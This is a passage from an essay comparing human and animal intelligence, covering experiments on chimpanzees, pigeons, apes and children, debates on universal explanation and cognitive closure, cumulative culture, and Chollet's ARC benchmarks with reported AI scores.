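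But Ayumu had practised for many sessions before he was compared with the students, who had not practised at all. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched him after practice. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) describes how Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students who beat him. Matsuzawa was displeased and told a visiting writer, "Really, I cannot believe this" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014).

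Ayumu may also be unusual for a chimpanzee. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put chimpanzee working memory at about two items, compared with Miller's seven for people. The gap is smaller if people hold only four, as Cowan argued. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own* reports that chimpanzees did as well as seven-year-old children on a task that required them to keep updating what they remembered. Some failures that look like forgetting have other causes. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees did worse as the number of numerals grew, even when the numerals stayed in view.

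Pigeons seem to do better than people at the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the others to show that it is empty. The player can then stay or switch. Most people stay, which wins only if their first guess was right. That happens one time in three, so switching wins two times in three.

In *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, Herbranson and Schroeder turned this into a game with three lit keys, which pigeons pecked to win grain. Students played it for points by touching squares on a screen, with no story about doors. In a second version, the experimenters changed the odds so that staying won two times in three. Six pigeons and six students played each version. The table shows how often they switched.

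| | Switching is better: start | Switching is better: end | Staying is better: start | Staying is better: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 36% | 96% | 30% | 4% |
| Students | 57% | 66% | 30% | 28% |

The students seem to have switched about as often as switching won, which was two-thirds of the time. That is a poor strategy, because it wins only about 56% of games, while always switching wins 67%.

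The students had only 200 trials, though, while the pigeons had up to 100 a day for 15 or 30 days. Herbranson and Schroeder doubt that this explains the gap, since the students' behavior hardly changed after the first 50 trials or so. But Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, found instead that students began to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did, and that most members of both groups never reached the best strategy. When switching won 90% of the time, every student and all but one pigeon learned to switch almost always. Part of the difficulty seems to be noticing the difference between winning one time in three and two times in three.

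Herbranson said in Live Science's *Pigeons Beat Humans at Solving 'Monty Hall' Problem* that different species often find very different solutions to the same problem. Pigeons probably keep track of which choices have been rewarded, while people try to work out the odds and get them wrong. A person who understands why switching is better, however, can switch every time from the first trial. They can also see that with a hundred doors, 98 of which the host opens, switching would win 99 times in a hundred, which a pigeon would presumably have to learn by trial and error.

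### A different body or a different mind?

Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, argue that people think they are more intelligent than other animals because they define intelligence by the tasks they care about. They note that dogs are much better at processing sounds and smells. But a dog's nose gives it information that people don't have, so this example doesn't show that dogs are better at working out what to do with the same information. The nutcracker supports their argument better, because a person in Balda's room could see everything that the bird could.

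Bats show how hard it can be to separate intelligence from a body and brain specialised for a task. A bat finds a moth in the dark by calling and listening for the echo, which returns from a metre away in about six thousandths of a second. Most of these calls are too high for people to hear, but people can learn a crude version of the skill using sounds they can hear. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues, and in 2021 Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and colleagues reported that both blind and sighted people had learned to do this in ten weeks. A bat still gets far more from an echo than any person does, but it also has suitable ears, a suitable voice and brain circuits that evolved for the job, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to intelligence.

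An octopus has to control eight arms with no bones or joints, which can bend anywhere. More than half of its neurons are in the arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain, stimulated the arm, and found that it still made a normal reaching movement. A person can't control arms like these, but has never had one to practise with. Using an arm in a new way is better evidence of an octopus's intelligence than making its usual movements. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues found in 2011 that octopuses could learn to steer one arm through a transparent maze towards food they could see.

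### Apes and two-year-olds

The strongest evidence for a difference specific to humans comes from giving several species the same tests. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. None of them had seen the 16 tasks before. Some tasks were physical, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or telling which of two amounts was larger, and others were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

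If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by about the same amount on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues expected them to lead only on the social tasks, because children need social skills to learn from the people around them. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
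| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The tie on causality depends on a single trial in which the children and apes had to use a stick to reach a reward. In that trial, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23% of the children. Children did better on the other three causality tasks, averaging 80% against 63% for chimpanzees. Leaving out the stick trial would put the children about 5 points ahead on physical tasks overall, still much smaller than their 38-point lead on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues mention another possibility, that people are better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts.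 That would be a more general advantage than the one they proposed.

All the experimenters were human, so the apes had to learn from another species and communicate with it. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that this mattered for these tasks. The apes did as well as the children at pointing to the cup they wanted, so they were at least willing to communicate.

The children's big advantage was therefore specialised, but it has unusually wide uses compared with a specialisation such as a nutcracker's memory for places, which helps the bird to find things. A child who is good at learning from others can acquire whatever skills they have, including ones that nobody had when the ability evolved. The study also tested children before they had had much chance to use this advantage, and adults would get nearly every task right.

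### Is the difference one of degree?

The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in the 1980s that there was no good evidence of any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, including fish, pigeons and chimpanzees. If one species does better than another on a test, Macphail said, it may see the display better, be hungrier, or find the response easier to make. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) summarises his view that all these animals learn mainly by linking events, and that people differ because only they have a language ability.

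Most of Macphail's colleagues hated the idea, and two of them called it an epitaph for their field. But in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, Zentall (2021) thinks it may be less implausible than it looks. He adds that it may be impossible to disprove, because nobody can be sure that a test suits two species equally well.

The nutcracker results are hard for Macphail to explain, because hunger and eyesight can't easily account for why the same birds, in the same chamber, were better than jays at remembering places but not colours. Macphail could say that nutcrackers pay more attention to places, but it is hard to see why attention wouldn't count as part of intelligence. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes another difference in attention between species. Monkeys and apes learn some sorting tasks faster when they can attend to one feature and ignore the rest, but pigeons don't. In *Macphail’s Null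 Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, Bastos and Taylor (2020) argue from research on birds that species do differ in intelligence and that some do more than link events. In their own experiment, keas (New Zealand parrots) combined information about numbers, objects and people when choosing tokens. The keas preferred a token from a jar with a higher proportion of winning tokens, and they took account of a barrier that put some tokens out of reach and of which experimenter tended to pick winners.

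Macphail made language the exception. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, think the gap between people and all other animals is wider and lies in reasoning about abstract relations. Suppose someone sees a card with two identical cups and has to match it with either a card showing two identical shoes or one showing a ball and a key. The shoes are the right match, although they look nothing like cups, because the two objects on each card are the same as each other. Penn and colleagues accept that other animals can respond to relations they can perceive, but think that none comes close to people at reasoning systematically about more abstract ones, such as whether two pairs share the same relation.

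Pigeons and baboons can learn to tell 16 identical pictures from 16 different ones, but they may be judging the amount of variety rather than grasping the concepts "same" and "different". Sixteen different pictures contain log₂ 16 = 4 bits of variety, two different pictures contain 1 bit, and identical pictures contain none. "Different" applies to two pictures as well as it does to sixteen, yet the animals do worse with fewer pictures, as expected if they are judging variety.

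Wasserman replied in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) that Penn and colleagues might be dismissing animals too quickly. In 2015, he and three Russian colleagues reported that two hooded crows could match pairs by relation, as in the example with the cups, although the birds had trained only on matching identical items.

Other psychologists accept the gap but explain it differently. Gentner and Christie (2008) think that people are born with a talent for relational thinking, and that this talent and language strengthen each other. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, suggests that symbols may produce the gap. Some evidence for this comes from chimpanzees, which can match pairs by relation after learning to use one token for "same" and another for "different".

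Recent experiments have found both differences and similarities between human thinking and that of other animals. European Scientist's *Learning sequential information separates humans from other primates* covers a 2023 study by Johan Lind and colleagues, in which bonobos failed to learn to tell two signals in one order from the same signals in the other order, even after more than 2,000 trials. People learned it almost at once. In 2025, Andreas Nieder's group found that two crows, like people, pick out the odd shape more easily when the other shapes are regular. Baboons don't show this effect, which had led Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues to propose in 2021 that only people are sensitive to geometric regularity. Also in 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues showed that chimpanzees looking for food change their minds when they get stronger evidence or learn that their earlier evidence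 was misleading.

Experiments with hooded crows suggest that humans aren't the only animals that can match pairs by relation. But these results don't overturn the claim by Penn and colleagues that humans get much further than other animals with abstract, systematic reasoning. The animals that succeed usually need a great deal of training and are successful in a few laboratory tasks, while children use relations in every part of life.

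### Fair tests

The primatologist Frans de Waal, quoted in *who is smarter* (2013), says that whether a person or an ape is smarter "depends on the task". His example is Ayumu, a poor choice given how well people did with practice. He makes a better case in a 2016 book, where he argues that researchers should judge each species by what it can sense and what it needs to do. For years elephants seemed unable to use tools, because they wouldn't pick up a stick to reach food. But an elephant that grips a stick with its trunk can't use the trunk to smell and feel for the food. In 2011 Preston Foerder and colleagues gave a young elephant called Kandula a large box, and he pushed it under some fruit and stood on it.

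*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a similar problem with a test given to dogs. An experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen and leaves the reward there. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and better tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects. A bad test can also make an animal look more capable than it is. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was picking up cues that his owner gave without knowing it.

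Psychologists have long tried to avoid mistakes like the one about Hans by following Morgan's canon, a rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher ability when a lower one would do. In *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes an opposite mistake, "anthropofabulation", which is to make human performance the standard and exaggerate how good it is. His remedy comes from David Hume, who said that when people and animals do the same thing, the same explanation should apply to both. Buckner later made the same complaint about comparisons of people with AI in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*.

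The experiments provide plenty of examples for his argument. If the pigeons had settled at 66% and the students at 96%, someone would probably have concluded that birds can't understand probability. In the task with many pictures, a minority of students responded to the amount of variety, as pigeons do. Most people fail Wason's card puzzle, so failing it wouldn't distinguish a crow from most people.

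### Do animal advantages count against human generality?

Cases where other animals outperform people count against the idea that people are better at everything, but few people in this dispute hold that idea. Like Carlsen's weakness against chess programs, these cases show how well people do at particular tasks, not how many tasks people can learn.

The nutcracker does support LeCun's argument in another way. It shows how much a brain can gain by specialising, and that people, despite their wider range of abilities, can't match specialised animals at every task.

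We can compare breadth without choosing a list of tasks by seeing how well each species can learn what another is good at. People learned Ayumu's task well enough to beat him, and they can learn to find their way by echoes and to solve the Monty Hall problem. Ayumu learned the order of the numerals, which is impressive for a chimpanzee, but people had to invent the numerals and teach them to him. People have learned far more of other species' skills than any other known species has.

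This comparison still favours people somewhat, because they design the experiments. If some animal is good at a kind of problem that people can't notice, nobody has tested that ability. On the other hand, people usually take these tests without the tools they would normally use. For example, Balda's student could have used a map of the floor to find every seed.

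## Could people learn anything, given enough time, paper and help from others?

A person with a pencil, endless paper and clear instructions can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Hassabis was appealing to this ability when, according to The Decoder, he called human brains and AI models "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Alan Turing described it in 1936, when "computer" was still a job title, and he based it on a person calculating on squared paper.

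Many Turing machines do very little. *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)*, a blog post by vinidlidoo about Hassabis's remark, gives the example of one that only detects palindromes. Hassabis presumably meant that brains are Turing complete and could run any program with unlimited time and memory. LeCun agreed in his reply that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, but wrote that such a person would be horribly inefficient at most problems.

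### Running a program by hand

The Ackermann function, a standard example in computer science, has three rules:

A(0, n) = n + 1

A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)

A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The third rule applies when m and n are both above zero. It turns A(1, 1) into A(0, A(1, 0)). The second rule turns A(1, 0) into A(0, 1), which is 2 by the first rule. That leaves A(0, 2), which is 3. Anyone who can copy symbols and add or subtract one can do this, but the work soon becomes unmanageable as m and n grow.

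| | Answer | Rules to apply | Time at one rule a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A(2, 2) | 7 | 27 | 27 seconds |
| A(3, 3) | 61 | 2,432 | 41 minutes |
| A(4, 1) | 65,533 | 2,862,984,010 | 91 years |
| A(4, 2) | a number with 19,729 digits | more than the answer itself | far longer than the age of the universe |

Mistakes are a smaller problem than time. Someone who slips once in every thousand steps has only about a 9% chance of getting A(3, 3) right. If they do each step three times and keep the majority answer, their chance rises above 99%.

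A person can also follow a program without understanding it. Suppose someone who has never heard of chess receives Deep Blue's program, with numbers in place of the names of the pieces and squares. They could in principle produce every move that Deep Blue would have made without knowing that they were playing a game. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a move that took it three minutes would take them more than a thousand years at one position a second. Afterwards they couldn't explain the move or play without the instructions, and they would be no closer to writing such a program themselves.

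Some very simple things are Turing complete too. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. It can run any program on a big enough grid, but somebody has to supply the program.

Hassabis's claim that a general system could learn anything computable is stronger. No computer program can literally do this, for a reason the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1963. For any program that predicts the next item in a sequence of heads and tails, a second program can run the first and always output the opposite of its prediction. The first program then gets every item in that sequence wrong, however much data it has. In 2006 Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity must be nearly that complex itself.

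Sequences built to defeat a particular learner hardly matter in a lawful world, and people may well be able to learn most of its regularities. But Turing completeness is no evidence that they can, because it concerns only whether people can run programs they already have.

### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, goes further than Hassabis. He thinks people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch first argued that the brain's hardware is Turing complete, so its only limits are speed and memory, and people can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he said, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

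The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that extra speed and memory wouldn't help. Deutsch replies that any special hardware in an extraterrestrial's brain can only be another computer, so an artificial device could calculate the same signals and a person connected to it could have the same thoughts. His reply relies on the principle that a computer can in theory imitate any physical object. In an article published by the Oxford Martin School, he uses the same principle to argue that AGI must be possible.

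Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and that people at this level can't add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thinks that even they could come up with the theory of quantum computing, except for people with damaged brains. He explains the other cases by what people have learned and what they want. For example, an acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, while his relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to emigrate. People do often learn more when they have to, but if any failure to learn can be explained by a lack of motivation, it is hard to see what evidence could count against him.

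Deutsch admits that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He argues that anyone can call any problem insoluble, so people should believe such a claim only if there is an explanation of why it is true. For undecidable statements, mathematicians have such explanations in the form of proofs. Deutsch's argument is a good reason to keep working on hard problems, but a barrier could exist that no one has explained.

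One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects more directly. They could compute A(5, 5) with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but don't think they would then understand the result. Deutsch has written that people can use computers to understand things, as they have used pencil and paper for centuries. Another participant answers that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together, unless the person can take the important points back into their own head and reason with them.

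Deutsch's own view of apes also weakens his argument. He told Patel he would guess that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. If so, people differ from apes in their minds rather than in having suitable hardware. The argument from Turing completeness doesn't show that the human mind, as it is, can reach every explanation.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished in 1975 between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He thinks the same inborn structure that makes some things easy to learn puts others out of reach. A child learns a language quickly because its brain allows only certain kinds of grammar, much as an embryo set to grow arms can't grow wings.

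Experiments on language suggest that people can learn rules that no human language has, though they seem to learn them differently from real ones. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* describes experiments in which the linguist Andrea Moro showed that some languages are impossible for the brain. In one, published in 2003, German speakers learned real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that no human language has, such as always putting "no" after the third word. Broca's area, a part of the brain that helps to process language, became more active as people got better at the real rules but not the invented ones. They seem to have treated the invented rules as puzzles and used other parts of the brain to learn them.

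The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it has no way of forming the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are real. McGinn thinks people are closed in the same way to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness.

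McGinn argues that people could look for the property of the brain that explains consciousness only by introspection or by studying the brain. People can observe their experiences through introspection, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Studying the brain reveals cells and signals, which a theory can explain without ever mentioning experience. McGinn adds that a complete theory would have to make a bat's experience of echoes intelligible to people, and he doesn't think anything could do that.

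McGinn admits that a long history of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He also mentions John Locke, who believed in the seventeenth century that people could never have a true science of matter, and who was apparently wrong. Auguste Comte made a similar mistake in 1835 when he wrote that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of. Within thirty years, astronomers were working it out from starlight.

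Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys are a poor comparison, because they don't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers. People do understand the question about consciousness. McGinn had already given a reply in his paper, that children often see a problem before they can grasp its solution. That is true, but most of those children can grasp the solution when they are older.

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry make a different objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). They think people may be able to state a true theory even if they can't imagine it or feel satisfied with it. Gravity is a good example. In an essay on chomsky.info, Chomsky recalls that Isaac Newton thought it absurd that bodies should attract each other across empty space, and never resolved the absurdity. Chomsky takes this as a sign that parts of nature are inconceivable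 to people. But Newton's equations predicted the motions of the planets, and students now learn them at school. If that counts as understanding gravity, people can understand things they can't imagine.

In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu accepts that consciousness could have a natural explanation that people will never find, but argues that McGinn's belief that such an explanation exists conflicts with his reasons for thinking people can't find it.

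Some true theories are probably beyond people, since no other species can understand everything and there is no evolutionary reason to expect humans to be an exception. But nobody can confidently identify one, because a problem people can never solve looks the same as one they haven't solved yet. Even if McGinn is right that people can't understand the theory that explains consciousness, they might still be able to understand nearly all others.

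### Explorers who starved

Deutsch and McGinn mostly discuss what human minds could understand in principle. In practice, people learn nearly everything useful from each other. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and techniques that people have improved over generations beyond what one person could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that cumulative culture, rather than individual cleverness, explains why people can live almost anywhere. He illustrates this with explorers who ran out of supplies.

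In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two British ships into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island in 1846, and in April 1848 the 105 surviving men set out on foot. All of them died, some after eating dead companions. Inuit families had lived in the region for generations and knew how to hunt seals at breathing holes, make warm clothes from caribou skins and build houses from snow. The sailors failed to work these things out in a year and a half on the ice.

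Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, as well as fish. After relations broke down, the three men gathered and ground nardoo for themselves. They ate plenty but kept getting weaker, probably because badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha's way of preparing it removed most of the enzyme, though they can't have known about vitamins. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until rescuers arrived.

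These were emergencies, and hunger and sickness make people less inventive. A hundred men would have struggled to find enough food near King William Island even if they had hunted as well as the Inuit. Another of Henrich's cases avoids these problems. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an Inuit group in northwest Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They lived without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them. The survivors were healthy, knew the Arctic well and had seen kayaks, but apparently couldn't reinvent them.

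Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich call this way of life the "cultural niche". The ASU News article *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) explains the idea with kayaks in the Arctic and fishing weirs in the Amazon, tools that let people spread across more kinds of habitat than any other species. In this account, people copy what works, often without knowing why it works, and small improvements build up over generations.

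Steven Pinker's theory of the "cognitive niche" gives reasoning a larger role. In a 2010 paper, he argued that people evolved to work out how plants and animals behave and to get past their defences with traps, poisons and plans, faster than those species could evolve a response. Language and cooperation made this reasoning more valuable, because people could share what they had worked out. He thinks people can reason about abstract subjects by reusing ideas that evolved for physical things, as when they say that prices rise. Pinker and Boyd and colleagues disagree about whether reasoning or copying did more to produce good tools, though neither side denies that people do both. Experiments can test this disagreement on a small scale.

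### A wheel that improved

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and colleagues asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. It rolls faster if the weights are close to the hub, and starts faster if they are off balance in the right direction. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and then passed the last two settings, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain.

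By their last try, the first students had wheels that took about 29 seconds. The fifth students got this down to about 25 seconds, close to the best possible time of about 23. The students then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.5, so their understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

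In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other worse, perhaps because they stopped trying wheels that would have taught them about the other factor.

Later experiments complicate this result. François Osiurak and colleagues repeated the experiment in Lyon and found that understanding improved along with the wheels, as they recall in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Their test had 24 questions and left out Derex's "no difference" option, so it may have picked up a gain that his shorter test missed. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024)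 report a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people, whose wheels also improved. But they argue that the task measures only what people do, so it can't show how people think.

Even in the original experiment, Derex and colleagues noticed that the students mostly tried sensible settings rather than copying blindly, which would have sped up the improvement. Still, the experiment shows that a group can come close to the best design when hardly anyone in it could explain why the design works. The Yandruwandha could have learned to prepare nardoo this way. The experiment can't show that a chain of five people does better than one persistent person, because nobody had all 25 tries to themselves.

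### A box with three stages

Other experiments compare people with animals. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. Sliding a door gave a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals, and stickers for the children.

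The children worked on the box together. They told each other what to do 23 times and gave away 215 stickers, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily handed over food. All 15 children who reached the last stage had copied others, received instructions or received gifts, and the 11 children who had done none of these did not reach it. Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity make cumulative culture possible.

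But they had not tested children working alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) did so with the same box.

| | Number tested | Time with the box | Reached the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in groups | 35 | 2.5 hours | 15 |
| Children alone | 35 | up to 20 minutes | 9 |
| Chimpanzees in groups | 33 | 30 hours | 1 |
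| Capuchins in one group | 22 at most | 53 hours | 0 |

The difference between 15 and 9 could easily be chance. Being in a group seems mainly to have helped children get started, since 27 of the children in groups solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 of those who were alone.

The result for lone children supports Pinker's view more than Henrich's. Without any help, a quarter of them solved in 20 minutes a problem that only one of 33 chimpanzees solved in 30 hours. But the children had the advantage of growing up in Britain, surrounded by doors, buttons and dials. The primatologist Victoria Horner, quoted in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, doesn't think the original study shows that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture at all. The article also raises the question of whether the children would have shared sweets as readily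 as stickers.

### Bees and chimpanzees that learn what they can't invent

Whether other animals have cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. Reindl and colleagues point out that some researchers include any technique that gets better when animals pass it on. Homing pigeons meet this definition because their routes get more direct when experimenters repeatedly replace one bird of a pair with a newcomer. Other researchers also require the result to be beyond what any individual could invent alone, and until recently only people seemed to meet that standard.

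Two studies published in 2024 challenged this. Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which they had to push a blue tab aside before they could push a red one and reach sugar water. Bees that had the box for up to 24 days never worked it out. The experimenters could train bees to do it only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. Yet a third of the untrained bees later paired with a trained one learned both steps without ever getting a reward for the first.

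van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that released peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. In three months none of them managed it, although both groups broke the lid off once and helped themselves. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned from watching. It was still difficult. A chimpanzee called Maggie saw the trick 289 times and never learned it.

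So animals, even bumblebees with fewer than a million neurons, can learn from each other what they apparently can't invent. But in both studies people invented the technique and taught it to the first animal, and neither study showed animals building on it. Chimpanzees may have built up some techniques by themselves. According to *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, Christophe Boesch argues that the ways wild chimpanzees crack nuts, extract honey and fish for termites look like improvements on older methods. Nobody saw the earlier stages, so this history is an inference. Reindl and colleagues mention the idea that human culture differs mainly in being open-ended. A pigeon's route can't get better than a straight line home, while people who can make a bow can go on to make a violin.

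### Does culture explain human generality away?

Hassabis offered science and the 747 as evidence of how general brains are. A 747 has about six million parts, and nobody could make one alone, even with a lifetime. Chollet similarly argues that civilisation, rather than the individual brain, improves itself. The achievements of millions of people over centuries are therefore poor evidence of what one brain can invent. The case of Henrich's explorers suggests that even a hundred people may not invent much in a short time.

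Projects such as the Boeing 747 are evidence of how much one brain can learn. Every engineer who worked on the 747 was born knowing nothing about aircraft, and a child from a hunter-gatherer family could have grown up to do the same job. Culture can't explain this ability to learn by itself, because it doesn't have the same effect on other species. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, and those that learned signs or symbols did better. But none has come close to the language of an ordinary six-year-old.

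Culture is therefore a large part of human generality. People can learn far more from others than they could work out alone, and what they learn includes tools for further learning, such as writing and mathematics. Hassabis has a good case if "general" refers to what a person can learn in a society with a great deal of existing knowledge, but a much weaker one if it refers to how well a person can handle an unfamiliar problem with nobody to ask.

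Roald Amundsen reached King William Island in 1903 and stayed almost two years. The local Inuit taught him to dress in furs and build snow houses. Neither he nor his ancestors had lived as the Inuit did, but he learned well enough to use their style of clothing on his way to the South Pole in 1911.

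## Should machines be tested against human abilities?

Chollet thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, and for that reason he wants researchers to measure AI against it. Scoring a mind requires choosing a set of tasks, and Chollet argues that no set is correct in an absolute sense. For now, researchers can meaningfully assess performance only on tasks that matter to people, so he calls a human frame of reference "necessary".

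He is right that every test needs a choice of tasks, but "necessary" is too strong. Balda and Kamil built a good test around what nutcrackers do. The better reason to use human tasks is that people want machines that can do them, and they would want this even if human intelligence were completely general.

### Intelligence as fast learning

Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can usually learn many other things, so skill at chess is evidence of a person's wider ability. Deep Blue's skill is not evidence of wider ability, because its engineers worked out how it should choose moves. According to Chollet, developers can give a program skill without intelligence by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and always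 copy the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play well, but a change to the game could ruin its play.

So Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out some details, his formula for learners that reach the same skill is

intelligence = the average over tasks of difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already met. Suppose two learners, both with priors worth 1, master a game of difficulty 6. The one that needs experience worth 2 scores 2, and the one that needs experience worth 11 scores 0.5. A learner with priors worth 11 and experience worth 1 would also score 0.5, because built-in knowledge lowers the score as much as practice does. Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, so he also designed a practical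 test.

### The ARC tests

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that every blue shape slides down until it hits something. The puzzles rely only on what Spelke calls core knowledge, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, and they avoid words and learned symbols. If everyone starts with the same prior knowledge and nobody has practised, the scores should mostly reflect how well people and machines learn.

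ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up, has since released two more versions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest, a set of small games with no instructions and no stated goal. Like Dubey and colleagues' altered games, they contain no familiar pictures such as keys, but the designers kept the basic expectations about objects and physics. The score for a level is

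(h ÷ a)²

where h is the number of moves that a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI needed. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating people.

AI scores have risen from near zero to high on all three versions of ARC-AGI. The early scores for the first two versions come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* and *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and the latest scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

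| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 0% (2020) | o3, 87.5% (2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3, 3% (2025) | Winner of the ARC Prize competition, 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 100% (December 2026) |

High scores no longer require the largest companies' models, either. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public competition leaderboard, using an open model on one graphics card without internet access.

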